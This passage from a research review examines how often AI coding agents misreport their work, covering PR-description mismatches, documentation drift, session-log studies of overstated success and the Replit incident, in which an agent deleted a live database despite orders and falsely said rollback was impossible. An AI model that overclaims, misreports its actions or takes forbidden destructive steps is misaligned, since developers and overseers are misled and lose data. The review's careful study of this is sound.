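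These PRs date from December 2024 to the start of August 2025, so the agents that wrote them were much weaker than today's. Codex wrote 21,799 of them, so an average over the whole set mostly describes Codex. When two teams get similar results from AIDev, they have usually counted the same PRs.

### Scoring a description against a diff

Gong and colleagues wanted to know how often agents' PR descriptions disagree with their diffs. They kept the closed PRs from projects with permissive licences and limited these to the six most common kinds of task, which left 23,247. That is too many to read, so they scored each one with a formula:

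*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. File type measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests. Task type measures whether the wording fits the PR's label, such as "bug fix". The total runs from 0 to 1, and Gong and colleagues flagged any PR that scored below 0.61.

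Suppose an agent edits the `credit_limit` function and writes that it also added tests, but the diff contains no test file. With invented values of 0.8 for scope, 0 for file type and 1 for task type, the PR scores 0.24 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.54, and the formula flags it.

Suppose the description claims that missing customers get `None`, but the new code still raises a `KeyError`. The description is about the right length (0.8), mentions the right kind of file (1) and reads like a bug fix (1). It scores 0.24 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.94, so the PR passes easily even though the description's main claim is false.

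File type has the largest weight in the formula. A PR that scores zero on file type can reach at most 0.60, so the formula always flags it. A PR that scores zero only on scope or only on task type can still reach 0.70. The formula is therefore best at catching descriptions that mention a kind of file the agent never touched, and it does not test what the code does.

It flagged 406 PRs, or 1.7%. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents:

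| Agent | PRs | Flagged | Merged, if flagged | Merged, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

The rate varied less by type of task. Routine maintenance had the highest rate, at 4.0%, followed by refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) at 3.5%. Documentation and test PRs had the lowest, at 1.0%.

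Two annotators read 974 PRs and classified the mismatches in the 432 that they judged partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4% of those, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholder or boilerplate text. Claims of unmade changes accounted for 74% of Copilot's misaligned PRs, while Cursor's descriptions most often left changes out.

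The 45.4% is a share of those 432 PRs, not of agents' PRs in general. It also depends on how the PRs were selected. The formula had already flagged 374 of the 974, so the group leans towards errors that the formula can catch. A false statement about behaviour, like the one that scored 0.94, could enter the group only through the other 600.

### How far to trust the 1.7%

Two of the researchers read those 600 PRs, which were the validation sample, and judged each description aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. By their judgements, about three in four of the PRs the formula flagged were misaligned (a precision of 0.742), and it found a little over half of the misaligned PRs (a recall of 0.548). The published figures imply that it flagged 31 PRs, 23 of them correctly, and missed 19 of the 42 misaligned ones.

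A simple correction would apply the same rates to the full set. About 301 of the 406 flagged PRs would be real cases (406 × 0.742). If those were 54.8% of all misaligned PRs, the total would be about 550, or 2.4% of the full set.

But Gong and colleagues stratified the 600 PRs by agent, task type and score. This ensures enough examples of each kind but changes the proportions. The formula flagged about 5% of the sample, compared with 1.7% of all the PRs. Each unflagged PR in the sample therefore represents more PRs than each flagged one does, so the 19 misaligned PRs the formula missed should count for more. Those 19 were 3.3% of the sample's unflagged PRs. If the same share of all 22,841 unflagged PRs were misaligned, the formula would have missed about 760, and the overall misalignment rate would be about 4.6%. That could be too high if the sample overrepresented error-prone agents such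 as Copilot. Weighting each sampled PR by the number it represents would give a better estimate.

Both calculations also leave out partial mismatches, because Gong and colleagues counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned when they measured the rate. A description that reports four changes correctly and invents a fifth might well fall into that group. The 1.7% is best read as the share of agents' PRs a rough filter flagged, and the share with at least one false statement could easily be several times larger.

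### Why so few flagged PRs were merged

Maintainers, the people who run a project, merged 28.3% of the flagged PRs and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues link this gap to reviewers' trust. The table suggests that the gap wasn't only due to reviewers noticing false descriptions and rejecting those PRs.

Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged PRs, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Among the other agents' PRs, they merged 107 of the 172 flagged ones, or 62%, and about 82% of the unflagged ones. Leaving out Copilot therefore shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to about 20. Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance for flagged PRs in a statistical model that accounted for the agent, the task type and the size of the change.

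Copilot's record may be due in large part to unfinished PRs whose descriptions are still only plans. Gong and colleagues tell reviewers to look for signs such as the marker "[WIP]", for "work in progress", and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". If the agent fails before it writes any code, the plan remains as the description of an empty diff until somebody closes the PR. The PR would then count as having a false description and as a rejection, although no reviewer had caught an error.

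Flagged PRs also averaged fewer reviews than the others (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). This fits abandoned drafts better than reviewers finding and discussing a false claim, though a reviewer might also close a bad PR without commenting.

Studies of rejected PRs support both explanations. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers 306 rejected bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. In 26, the agent had failed, become unreachable or hit a usage limit, and some of these PRs had no commits. In 17, the fix was wrong or incomplete, and one reviewer complained that "this PR is not doing what it says". The researchers could find no clear reason for the rejection of 151, almost half.

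Rejections often go unexplained in other samples too. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, examined 654 rejected PRs, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. Nobody had explained the decision in 67.9% of them, or in 80.7% of Copilot's. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports visible technical failures in only 35.7% of 353 rejected agent PRs. Many of the others were rejected for duplication, inactivity or similar reasons. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer compared the description with the code.

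A false description is most harmful when someone believes it and merges the PR. Maintainers merged 115 of the flagged PRs, about 0.5% of the full set, and an unknown number of others whose false descriptions the filter missed.

Those 115 PRs took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, against 16.0 for the others, and Gong and colleagues conclude that each mismatch wastes around 40 hours. But nobody need have been working on the PR during that time. Nor did every agent's flagged PRs take longer. Codex's took 38.6 hours, against 5.7 for its other PRs, while the few flagged PRs by Copilot and Devin that were merged took less time than those agents' other PRs.

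### Code changes with no change to documentation

A PR description covers one change, but a project's guides and manuals have to stay correct after every change. In *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) found that agents changed no documentation file in 63.2% of the 29,669 AIDev PRs that changed at least one code file.

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn counted pull requests (PRs) that changed code without changing documentation, and used this as a stand-in for drift. They did not check whether any document had become false. They sorted files by name and location, so a README or anything in a `docs` folder counted as documentation and a Python file counted as code. If an agent changes the function `credit_limit` and corrects its docstring, the PR counts as drift because both are in one Python file, even though they still agree. If the agent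 instead ignores the docstring and adds an unrelated line to the project's list of recent changes, the PR counts as documented.

Many changes also need no new documentation. The rate was 55.2% for new features, 76.8% for bug fixes and 77.5% for refactoring. Refactoring is supposed to preserve behaviour, and a bug fix often makes the code match its existing documentation. For example, going back to `limits.get(customer)` would make the old docstring correct again without any edit to it.

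It isn't clear whether people do better. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no human comparison, because AIDev does not list the files that human PRs changed. Other teams have since fetched those lists from GitHub, so the comparison is now possible. Wen and colleagues found that 13–20% of human code changes triggered a comment change, but that figure isn't comparable, because they counted comments and looked at small edits rather than whole PRs.

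A controlled test gives a better idea of what agents do when documentation might need updating. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) collects 292 cases from open-source projects, including 205 where the documentation needed a change and 87 where it should have been left alone. On the 117 cases reserved for the main evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed only three of the 82 necessary updates but made 25 unnecessary ones in the other 35 cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 missed 17 and made five unnecessary updates. Some of the "unnecessary" labels are uncertain because *DOGBENCH* sometimes inferred them from the lack of any documentation change in the following 90 days.

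When agents did write documentation, it was often inaccurate. In an audit of 1,267 of the agents' patches, 36.6% misstated how the software behaves, 6.1% contained invented content, and 13.3% corrected one page but left another out of date. One patch concerned Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers. An agent wrote that a new method was the default for both installations and upgrades, but releases created with the previous version kept the old method after an upgrade. The patch contradicted itself by giving the correct rule further down. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn's method would have counted such a PR as documented.

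These agents are newer than those in AIDev, though no longer the newest. They had one attempt and no internet access. Two of the benchmark's authors work for a company that sells documentation agents.

### Do undocumented changes lead to more fixes?

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also examined whether PRs without documentation were followed by more bug-fix PRs touching the same files. At first the opposite seemed true. PRs with documentation were followed by an average of 3.78 fixes within 30 days, compared with 2.11 for PRs without it.

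However, the documented PRs were much larger. They changed an average of 16.34 code files, compared with 4.17 for undocumented PRs, and each extra file is another place where somebody may later find a bug. Measuring the rate per file accounts for this difference in size. Within 30 days, a later fix touched 14.1% of the code files from documented PRs and 15.3% of those from undocumented ones. Multiplying these rates by the average numbers of files gives about 2.3 files touched by a later fix per documented PR and 0.6 per undocumented one.

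The reversed link is small, a difference of 1.2 percentage points at 30 days and 1.7 at 90 days (8.6% and 11.7% more fixes in relative terms). It held among small changes to a file, including those of one to five lines, where the rates were 15.6% and 11.9%. But De Michele and Tantithamthavorn did not control for the type of task. Bug fixes seldom come with documentation, and code that has just needed one repair may well need another, which alone could produce a gap of this size.

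The 90-day figures also cover less than 90 days for most of the PRs. Codex accounts for 65.8% of them, and according to *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) its PRs in the dataset begin on 16 May 2025. The data end on 4 August, 80 days later, so no Codex PR can have a full 90 days of data.

The same limit also applies to their finding that neglect tends to continue. When an agent changed a code file without documentation, a later PR touching that file included documentation within 90 days in 24.0% of cases, compared with 48.2% for files whose earlier change had been documented. Part of the difference arises because some teams care more about documentation than others. Within the same project, the estimated difference was 18.9 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 34.8. The later documentation may have concerned other code, so these figures are better evidence of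 a habit than of the repair of a particular gap.

### Code first, documentation afterwards

When agents commit code and documentation changes separately, they usually commit the code first. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) found 4,386 multi-commit AIDev PRs that changed both. Code came first in 47.3% of them and documentation in 10.0%. In the remaining 42.6%, both first appeared in the same commit, which hides the order. Excluding those PRs, code came first in 82.5%.

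Commits record when an agent saved its work, not when it wrote each part. An agent might draft a guide before writing the code but commit the code first. One project also supplied 8,911 of the 33,097 PRs in the wider analysis. Gao and Chen allowed for this by resampling whole projects, which gave a fairly narrow interval of 78.7% to 86.0% around the 82.5% figure.

If the agent does write the documentation last, it can describe the finished code, which should reduce claims about features it planned but never built. But documentation based on finished code tends to present the code's mistakes as intended behavior, so it is less useful as a check than a document written first.

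Gao and Chen also examined 557 recorded sessions and found no case of an agent explicitly using a document to check its code. Agents may have made such comparisons in their reasoning, which the method could not detect. Agents were also less likely than usual to run a test just after reading documentation, even when Gao and Chen controlled for the stage of the task.

Some of this documentation isn't for people at all. Agents changed AGENTS.md, an instruction file for other agents, in 692 of the PRs.

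### What a 40-second merge implies

In De Michele and Tantithamthavorn's study, the median time from opening to merging was 40 seconds for merged pull requests with documentation and 184 seconds for those without.

At around 240 words a minute, a person could read about 160 words in 40 seconds. That might be enough for a short description, but not for a change to a dozen files. So for at least half of the documented PRs, probably nobody studied the diff on GitHub between opening and merging. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn note that merging in this dataset is largely automated, but still suggest that documentation may speed it up by making the purpose of a change clearer. That could apply to the slower PRs, but it is unlikely to explain a median of 40 seconds.

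These times are measured from when the PR opens, though, and a developer may have already read the whole change in the agent's own interface and opened the PR as a formality. The median also doesn't show the long tail. The average was 17.8 hours for documented PRs and 10.0 hours for the rest, so some PRs evidently waited a long time for someone to act on them.

Like the merge times, the rate of comments suggests that many of these PRs received little review. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* kept only PRs that were closed, came from permissively licensed projects, and had received at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator. That left 7,156. Gong and colleagues used the same filters without the comment requirement, added a mild restriction on task type, and kept 23,247. So roughly seven in ten of these PRs closed without a review or comment from anyone but their creator,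 and automated reviewers may have written some of the comments on the others.

People seem to have become more careful since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked a different set of public projects and found that the median time to merge an agent's PR rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. The share of projects that merged all their agent PRs without review fell steadily over the period. Projects that skipped reviews seemed to do so selectively, merging 69% of agents' test PRs without one but only 25% of their bug fixes.

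The gap between agents and people has not closed, however. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 PRs to Java projects, most of them small. Agent-assisted PRs changed more lines of code than human ones but took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, compared with 9.7 hours for human PRs. When people do review AI-generated code, they may have to do more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

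### Agents and people compared by text similarity

Two teams used AIDev to compare agents' descriptions with people's. Both relied on text similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then measures how close the two lists are, with 1 as the closest.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compares descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. The agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to their diffs on every measure. Median similarity was 0.938 for agents and 0.935 for people with one embedding model, and 0.830 and 0.807 with another. A simpler measure based on shared words gave 0.094 and 0.068.

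Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared samples of 647 agent PRs and 571 human ones. Agents did better than people on commit messages, with a median score of 0.72 against 0.68, but worse on PR descriptions, with 0.86 against 0.88. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents are precise about single commits but weaker at summarising a whole PR.

Neither study shows who tells the truth more often, because similarity mostly reflects the subject of a text. Consider these two descriptions of a change to `credit_limit`:

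- "Return None for a missing customer instead of raising KeyError."
- "Raise KeyError for a missing customer instead of returning None."

They use almost the same words, and any diff that resembles one will resemble the other. At most one can be true.

Pham and Ghaleb measured how similar PR descriptions were to the commit messages, not to the code, so an agent that invents a test in its commit message and repeats the claim in the PR description will score well. For commit messages, they had a small language model write its own message from the diff and compared the agent's message with that, which made another model's guess the standard. They acknowledge that similarity may not capture factual correctness.

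In Ogenrwot and Businge's results, scores from the first embedding model cluster near the top of the scale, with the lowest of the 24,014 agent descriptions at 0.72. Pairing each description with the diff from another PR would have been a useful control, because unrelated pairs might score nearly as high. Merged PRs are also a favourable sample, since they exclude most abandoned drafts.

Gong and colleagues tested an embedding model on their 600 hand-labelled PRs, and it did little better than chance. Of the PRs it flagged, 8.3% were misaligned, compared with 7% (42 of 600) in the whole set.

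Message length may also complicate the comparison. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found that Claude Code's commit messages had a median length of 73 words, compared with 10 for messages written by people on the same projects in the same period. A longer message can mention more of the diff and so resemble it more closely, but it also contains more claims that could be wrong.

In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) used a measure that doesn't depend on similarity: they checked which files had changed in PRs labelled as documentation work. Of these PRs, 29.0% of agents' and 16.6% of people's changed no documentation file. Some of the labels may be wrong, but a language model assigned AIDev's task labels, so the mistake may not be the agent's. The label can also be correct when no documentation file changes, because improving docstrings is documentation work done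 inside code files.

### Invented content in commit messages

Somebody still has to read the statements to find the false ones. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) gave diffs from public projects to three small language models they had trained to write commit messages. Two of the researchers then examined 268 messages from each model. They counted a message as a hallucination if it conflicted with the diff, contradicted itself or otherwise departed from what the model had been asked to do.

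The rates were 14.2%, 19.5% and 21.6%, and conflict with the diff was by far the most common fault. One message described a fix "for protocol version 3" in Nomad, a program for running software across many machines, but the new code used the condition `ProtocolVersion < 3`, which applies to the versions before 3. The message describes the opposite of what the code does, yet naming the right program, feature and number would raise its score on any similarity test.

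The annotators could not judge another 6–16% of the messages without more knowledge of the project. They also accepted any message that meant the same as the human developer's, so they would have accepted one that repeated the developer's error.

*Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024) found a lower rate, with 6% of messages by an early version of ChatGPT making too many unsupported statements, usually about the reason for the change. That category was narrower, and errors from misreading the diff were counted separately. When a diff was long and varied, ChatGPT tended to focus on the beginning and could miss the main change.

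Readers may like such messages anyway. In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026), human evaluators generally rated messages by language models higher than those by people. The ratings covered clarity and completeness as well as correctness, so they don't measure how many statements were false.

None of these percentages is an error rate for current coding agents. The models in the 2025 study were very small by today's standards and were given only someone else's diff, so they had to infer its purpose. A coding agent has the request and has made the change itself, which should make its description of the code more accurate. But it also writes about things that leave no trace in the repository, such as which tests it ran. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of testing and other checks in agents' PRs, cautions that a fluent description does not establish that any verification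 took place. To check such a claim, a researcher needs the session record.

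## Session logs: how often agents misreport their work to developers

Some developers make their session records public. SpecStory saves conversations with coding agents as text files in the project folder, and some of its users commit them to public repositories along with the code. Entire.io records the sessions of developers who opt in and links them to the resulting commits. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 Entire.io sessions from more than 700 repositories. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

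Users in these sessions pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Only some of those objections concerned what the agent had said about its own work.

### Complaints about false reports

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, of which 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to list episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass with the same model removed almost half of the candidates because the quoted messages didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

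Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. Tang and colleagues used this label when an agent claimed a success that had not happened, reported an action it had not taken, or overstated how much it had covered. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could have more than one label.

In one session, a developer asked the agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that everything was complete and working. The agent replied that all 10 items were in place and that the whole chain of functions was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

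The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which a developer visibly objected, not of all sessions or reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions. It excludes false reports that nobody noticed and those that a developer noticed and fixed without objecting. Some kinds of problem are easier to notice than others, which distorts the ranking. If developers object to every broken instruction but catch only one false report in three, 300 false reports will appear in the data as 100.

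The second pass probably removed some real cases too. About 4,900 of the discarded candidates were claims that an agent had not done something, when the log might have omitted the action. SpecStory's files don't always include the commands that an agent ran, so the researchers had good reason to drop these candidates. But the log would look the same if an agent had reported work it never did.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. That share can rise even if agents misreport their work less often. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages and the share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand messages.

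A change in the mix of tools may also explain some of the rise. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents, compared with 20.36% for agents inside a code editor, and the command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months. The share also rose within each group, but the increases were not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that training may reward working code and confident announcements of completion more than honest reporting.

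They also found that agents rarely corrected themselves. Of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem without prompting in 2.99% and after the developer objected in 91.49%. Much of this difference comes from the method, though. An episode normally entered the data only if the developer had objected, so an agent that quickly caught its own false claim would usually not appear.

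### Checking reports that nobody had complained about

Measuring how common false claims are requires checking reports whether or not the user objected, as Yang and colleagues did. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one complete report from each of the 467 that had a suitable one. They then excluded 16 reports that were not about work the agent had done and 16 that were too unclear to classify, which left 435.

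One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool outputs that came before it, and another verified the judgements. A claim counted as faithful if the records supported everything it covered, including the conditions and software version it referred to. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went identifiably beyond what they established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. If the evidence was missing, the researchers left the claim unresolved.

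The researchers accepted, for example, one agent's claim that the command `npm install` had generated a particular file. The agent never checked that the file existed, but the file had been absent beforehand, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. Another agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The researchers judged this claim unfaithful because the code used a "Load more" button.

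Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 33% to 42%. Sixty-two reports had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

A single false claim counts against a whole report, so the share of claims that were unfaithful is lower than the share of reports. Yang and colleagues used their annotations to score an automatic checker, FaithDetector, and their published accuracy figures imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims in that test, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful. The 57 worst reports must account for at least two-thirds of all the unfaithful claims, so a typical report had few or none.

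The 37% figure may be too low or too high. It may be too low because the researchers kept all 435 reports in the total even when they couldn't resolve some of the claims, and they may have missed others. It may be too high because they counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence, even if it later turned out to be true. One person made the initial judgements, and the verifier could see them. The developers were also early adopters working in public, and abandoned sessions may have left no log. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the figure as applying to the reports they sampled, not to coding agents in general.

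Tang and colleagues found about 18 complaints about false reports per 100 sessions, counting every report in each session. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37 of every 100 reports, even though they looked at only one report per session. The gap suggests that developers leave many unfaithful claims unchallenged, but it is only a rough guide because the studies used different samples and rules. Users also had no reason to challenge a claim that the agent hadn't checked but that happened to be right.

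Many of the unfaithful reports probably came from sessions that went fairly well. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Human raters gave similar scores to a sample of 100 sessions. Far more than 12.5% of reports had an unfaithful claim, so the sessions that scored below 50 don't seem to account for most of them.

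### What the false claims were about

To classify the errors, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases. They started from 1,221 examples that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. Because a model may apologise for a mistake it didn't make, they also compared each claim with the records, and set aside the 56 of 395 claims for which the records were inconclusive. They sorted the remaining 339 into four categories, and a few claims belong to more than one.

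| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent asked to add dropdown menus reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the page still used text boxes. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound without any test that isolated it. |
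| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent edited a list on the settings page, then reported the change as being on a different part of the screen. |

The most common of the three forms of overstated task success (110 claims) was reporting that something was complete when a required part was missing. In 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour that the code didn't provide under some condition. One agent raised the default number of results a service returned from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied.

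In the remaining 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. For example, an agent repaired a plugin that was hanging and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should now start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report could have given the test result, said that the test used a stand-in, and noted that startup in the real program still needed checking.

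Agents can misreport observations because of how they read their tools' output. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left a line showing that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". The program prints that line whether or not it finds errors, and a later check found an error.

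Faulty technical explanations are mistakes about how software works. They differ from unfaithful explanations, which misstate why the model itself did something.

The 69.3% covers errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Overstated success is probably the easiest kind to notice, because a user who is told that a feature works will try it and see it fail. Users may never find out that an agent explained a bug wrongly, particularly if the repair works anyway.

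### Three reports with real work behind them

The agents in these cases had usually done a lot of real work, which makes the false claims harder to spot. For example, the agent that passed 225 tests and then pushed to the wrong branch had successfully combined the PR's changes with conflicting newer changes in the main version before it reported "Done".

The user noticed because the PR still showed conflicts. The agent investigated and pushed again, this time using the branch name the PR expected but still to the main repository, so the PR didn't change. The agent then worked out that the branch was in the contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository), pushed the changes there, and confirmed that the PR contained them and could merge. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed the problem, because the code was fine. The problem was visible on the PR page, but the agent had not checked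 it before reporting.

The agent that reported a live service as "deployed and healthy" also had a real result to cite, a healthy status for the older version. The status message included the commit it applied to, so anyone could have found the mismatch by comparing that commit with the one containing the fix. A reader who saw only the word "healthy" would have missed it and might have stopped watching a service that still had the bug.

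The filter case is the hardest of the three to catch, because the code described in the agent's report exists. The program let developers restore earlier agent sessions from a branch, and the user wanted it to leave out sessions that already belonged to the main branch. The agent wrote code to look up the main branch's sessions and a loop to remove them from the list. The tests passed, and the agent reported that the function filters out those sessions before displaying the results.

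This simplified sketch in Python shows what went wrong:

```python
def look_up(branch):
    if branch.latest_commit.has_checkpoint:
        return branch.latest_commit.checkpoint, None
    main_ids = find_main_sessions()
    return find_older_checkpoint(branch), main_ids

checkpoint, main_ids = look_up(branch)
sessions = checkpoint.sessions
if main_ids:
    sessions = [s for s in sessions if s.id not in main_ids]
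```

A checkpoint is a saved record of agent sessions. If the latest commit on the branch has one, the function returns on its third line, before it searches for the main branch's sessions. `main_ids` is then `None`, so the program skips the filter and shows every session. If the latest commit has no checkpoint, the filter works.

A reviewer who searched the diff for the filter would find it, and would see it work if they ran it on the right kind of branch. To discover the error, they would have to trace the function for a branch whose latest commit has a checkpoint, or test that case. The formula that Gong and colleagues used on PR descriptions would not catch the error either, because the agent changed the right kind of file and described the change in suitable terms.

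### The work that follows a challenge

Yang and colleagues also measured what happened after a user challenged a false claim. They followed each case from the report to the last piece of work on the disputed point, leaving out unrelated requests in between.

| Measure | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded time, minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

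The means are well above the medians because a few cases took far longer than the rest. Half of the cases took less than six minutes of recorded time.

That time covers only the periods when the agent was responding or running tools. It excludes the gaps in which the user read the answer, tested the software or typed a reply. If a developer spent half an hour finding out why a page was still broken, that would add nothing to the total unless the agent was working at the same time.

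It also includes work that would have been needed even if the agent had reported honestly. If the agent with the 225 passing tests had said that it could not find the contributor's branch, somebody would still have had to find it and push the changes there. To measure the extra work caused by a false claim, researchers would need a matched group of sessions with the same unfinished work but accurate reports. Yang and colleagues had no such group, so their figures can't separate that extra work from the rest of the work that followed a challenge.

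The same problem affects their finding on users' moods. They classified 849 user messages from these cases and found dissatisfaction in 40.28%, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. The figure falls to 30.71% without each user's initial objection, which is bound to sound unhappy. But users in these cases often had broken software as well as a false report, and broken software is annoying even when the agent reports it honestly.

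These are also only the cases that somebody noticed. A false claim that nobody catches adds no follow-up time to the log. It might be harmless or cause a failure weeks later that nobody connects with the report. Researchers can't tell from session logs which is more common, and they can't go back and test because the original software environments no longer exist. Controlled tests such as OverclaimBench are one way to avoid this problem.

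### The Replit database

In one public incident, an agent's false account affected a user's decisions, although he discovered the error quickly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent more than 100 hours building an app with an agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

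The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, saying that the agent had told him a rollback (restoring an earlier version) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked.

According to SaaStr, this false information "nearly prevented data recovery". Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement and found it was wrong. He had posted about the deletion on 18 July, so the delay was probably no more than a day or two. Still, if he had taken the agent's word as final, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand or given up on it.

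Most of the evidence for what the agent wrote comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and called the deletion unacceptable. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports his explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". This lack of access could explain why the agent was wrong about the rollback feature, without any intention to deceive. It less fully explains the agent's claim to have destroyed every version, because that claim was about its own actions.

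Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, giving the agent access to Replit's documentation, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. The documentation should help the agent answer questions about what Replit can do, but it would not stop the agent from misdescribing what it had done. Lemkin had also complained about that before the deletion. He wrote that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test, an automated check of one small part of a program.

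Fortune also reported the agent's statement that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. This may not be the real reason for the deletion, since the explanation came from the same model that had just been wrong about the rollback, but many people accepted it.

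## Controlled tests: whether agents truthfully report what they did and why

Session logs can be missing commands and can contain false reports that no user noticed. Controlled tests avoid both problems because researchers can set an agent the same task many times, record everything it does, and work out what an accurate report would have contained. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with OverclaimBench, which gives an agent a set of files to review and compares its account of the review with the files it opened.

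### How OverclaimBench works

There are five tasks, and each ends in a short written brief.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers and returns them |
| Review of a company's infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
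| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next stretch of work | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success while failing |

The agent can do all of this work. Its tools all work, and the files for each task fit in the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The largest set, the proofs, would fill 76% of the smallest window among the eight proprietary models. The prompts put no pressure on the agent to hide anything, and they include an instruction to report how it scoped its review.

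To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues listed every line that occurs in only one of the files. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool call, such as a search or a command that prints the file. A file does not count if only its name appeared. Lines read by a subagent, a second agent that the first one launches to do part of the job, also count. A program uses the transcript to determine which files were touched.

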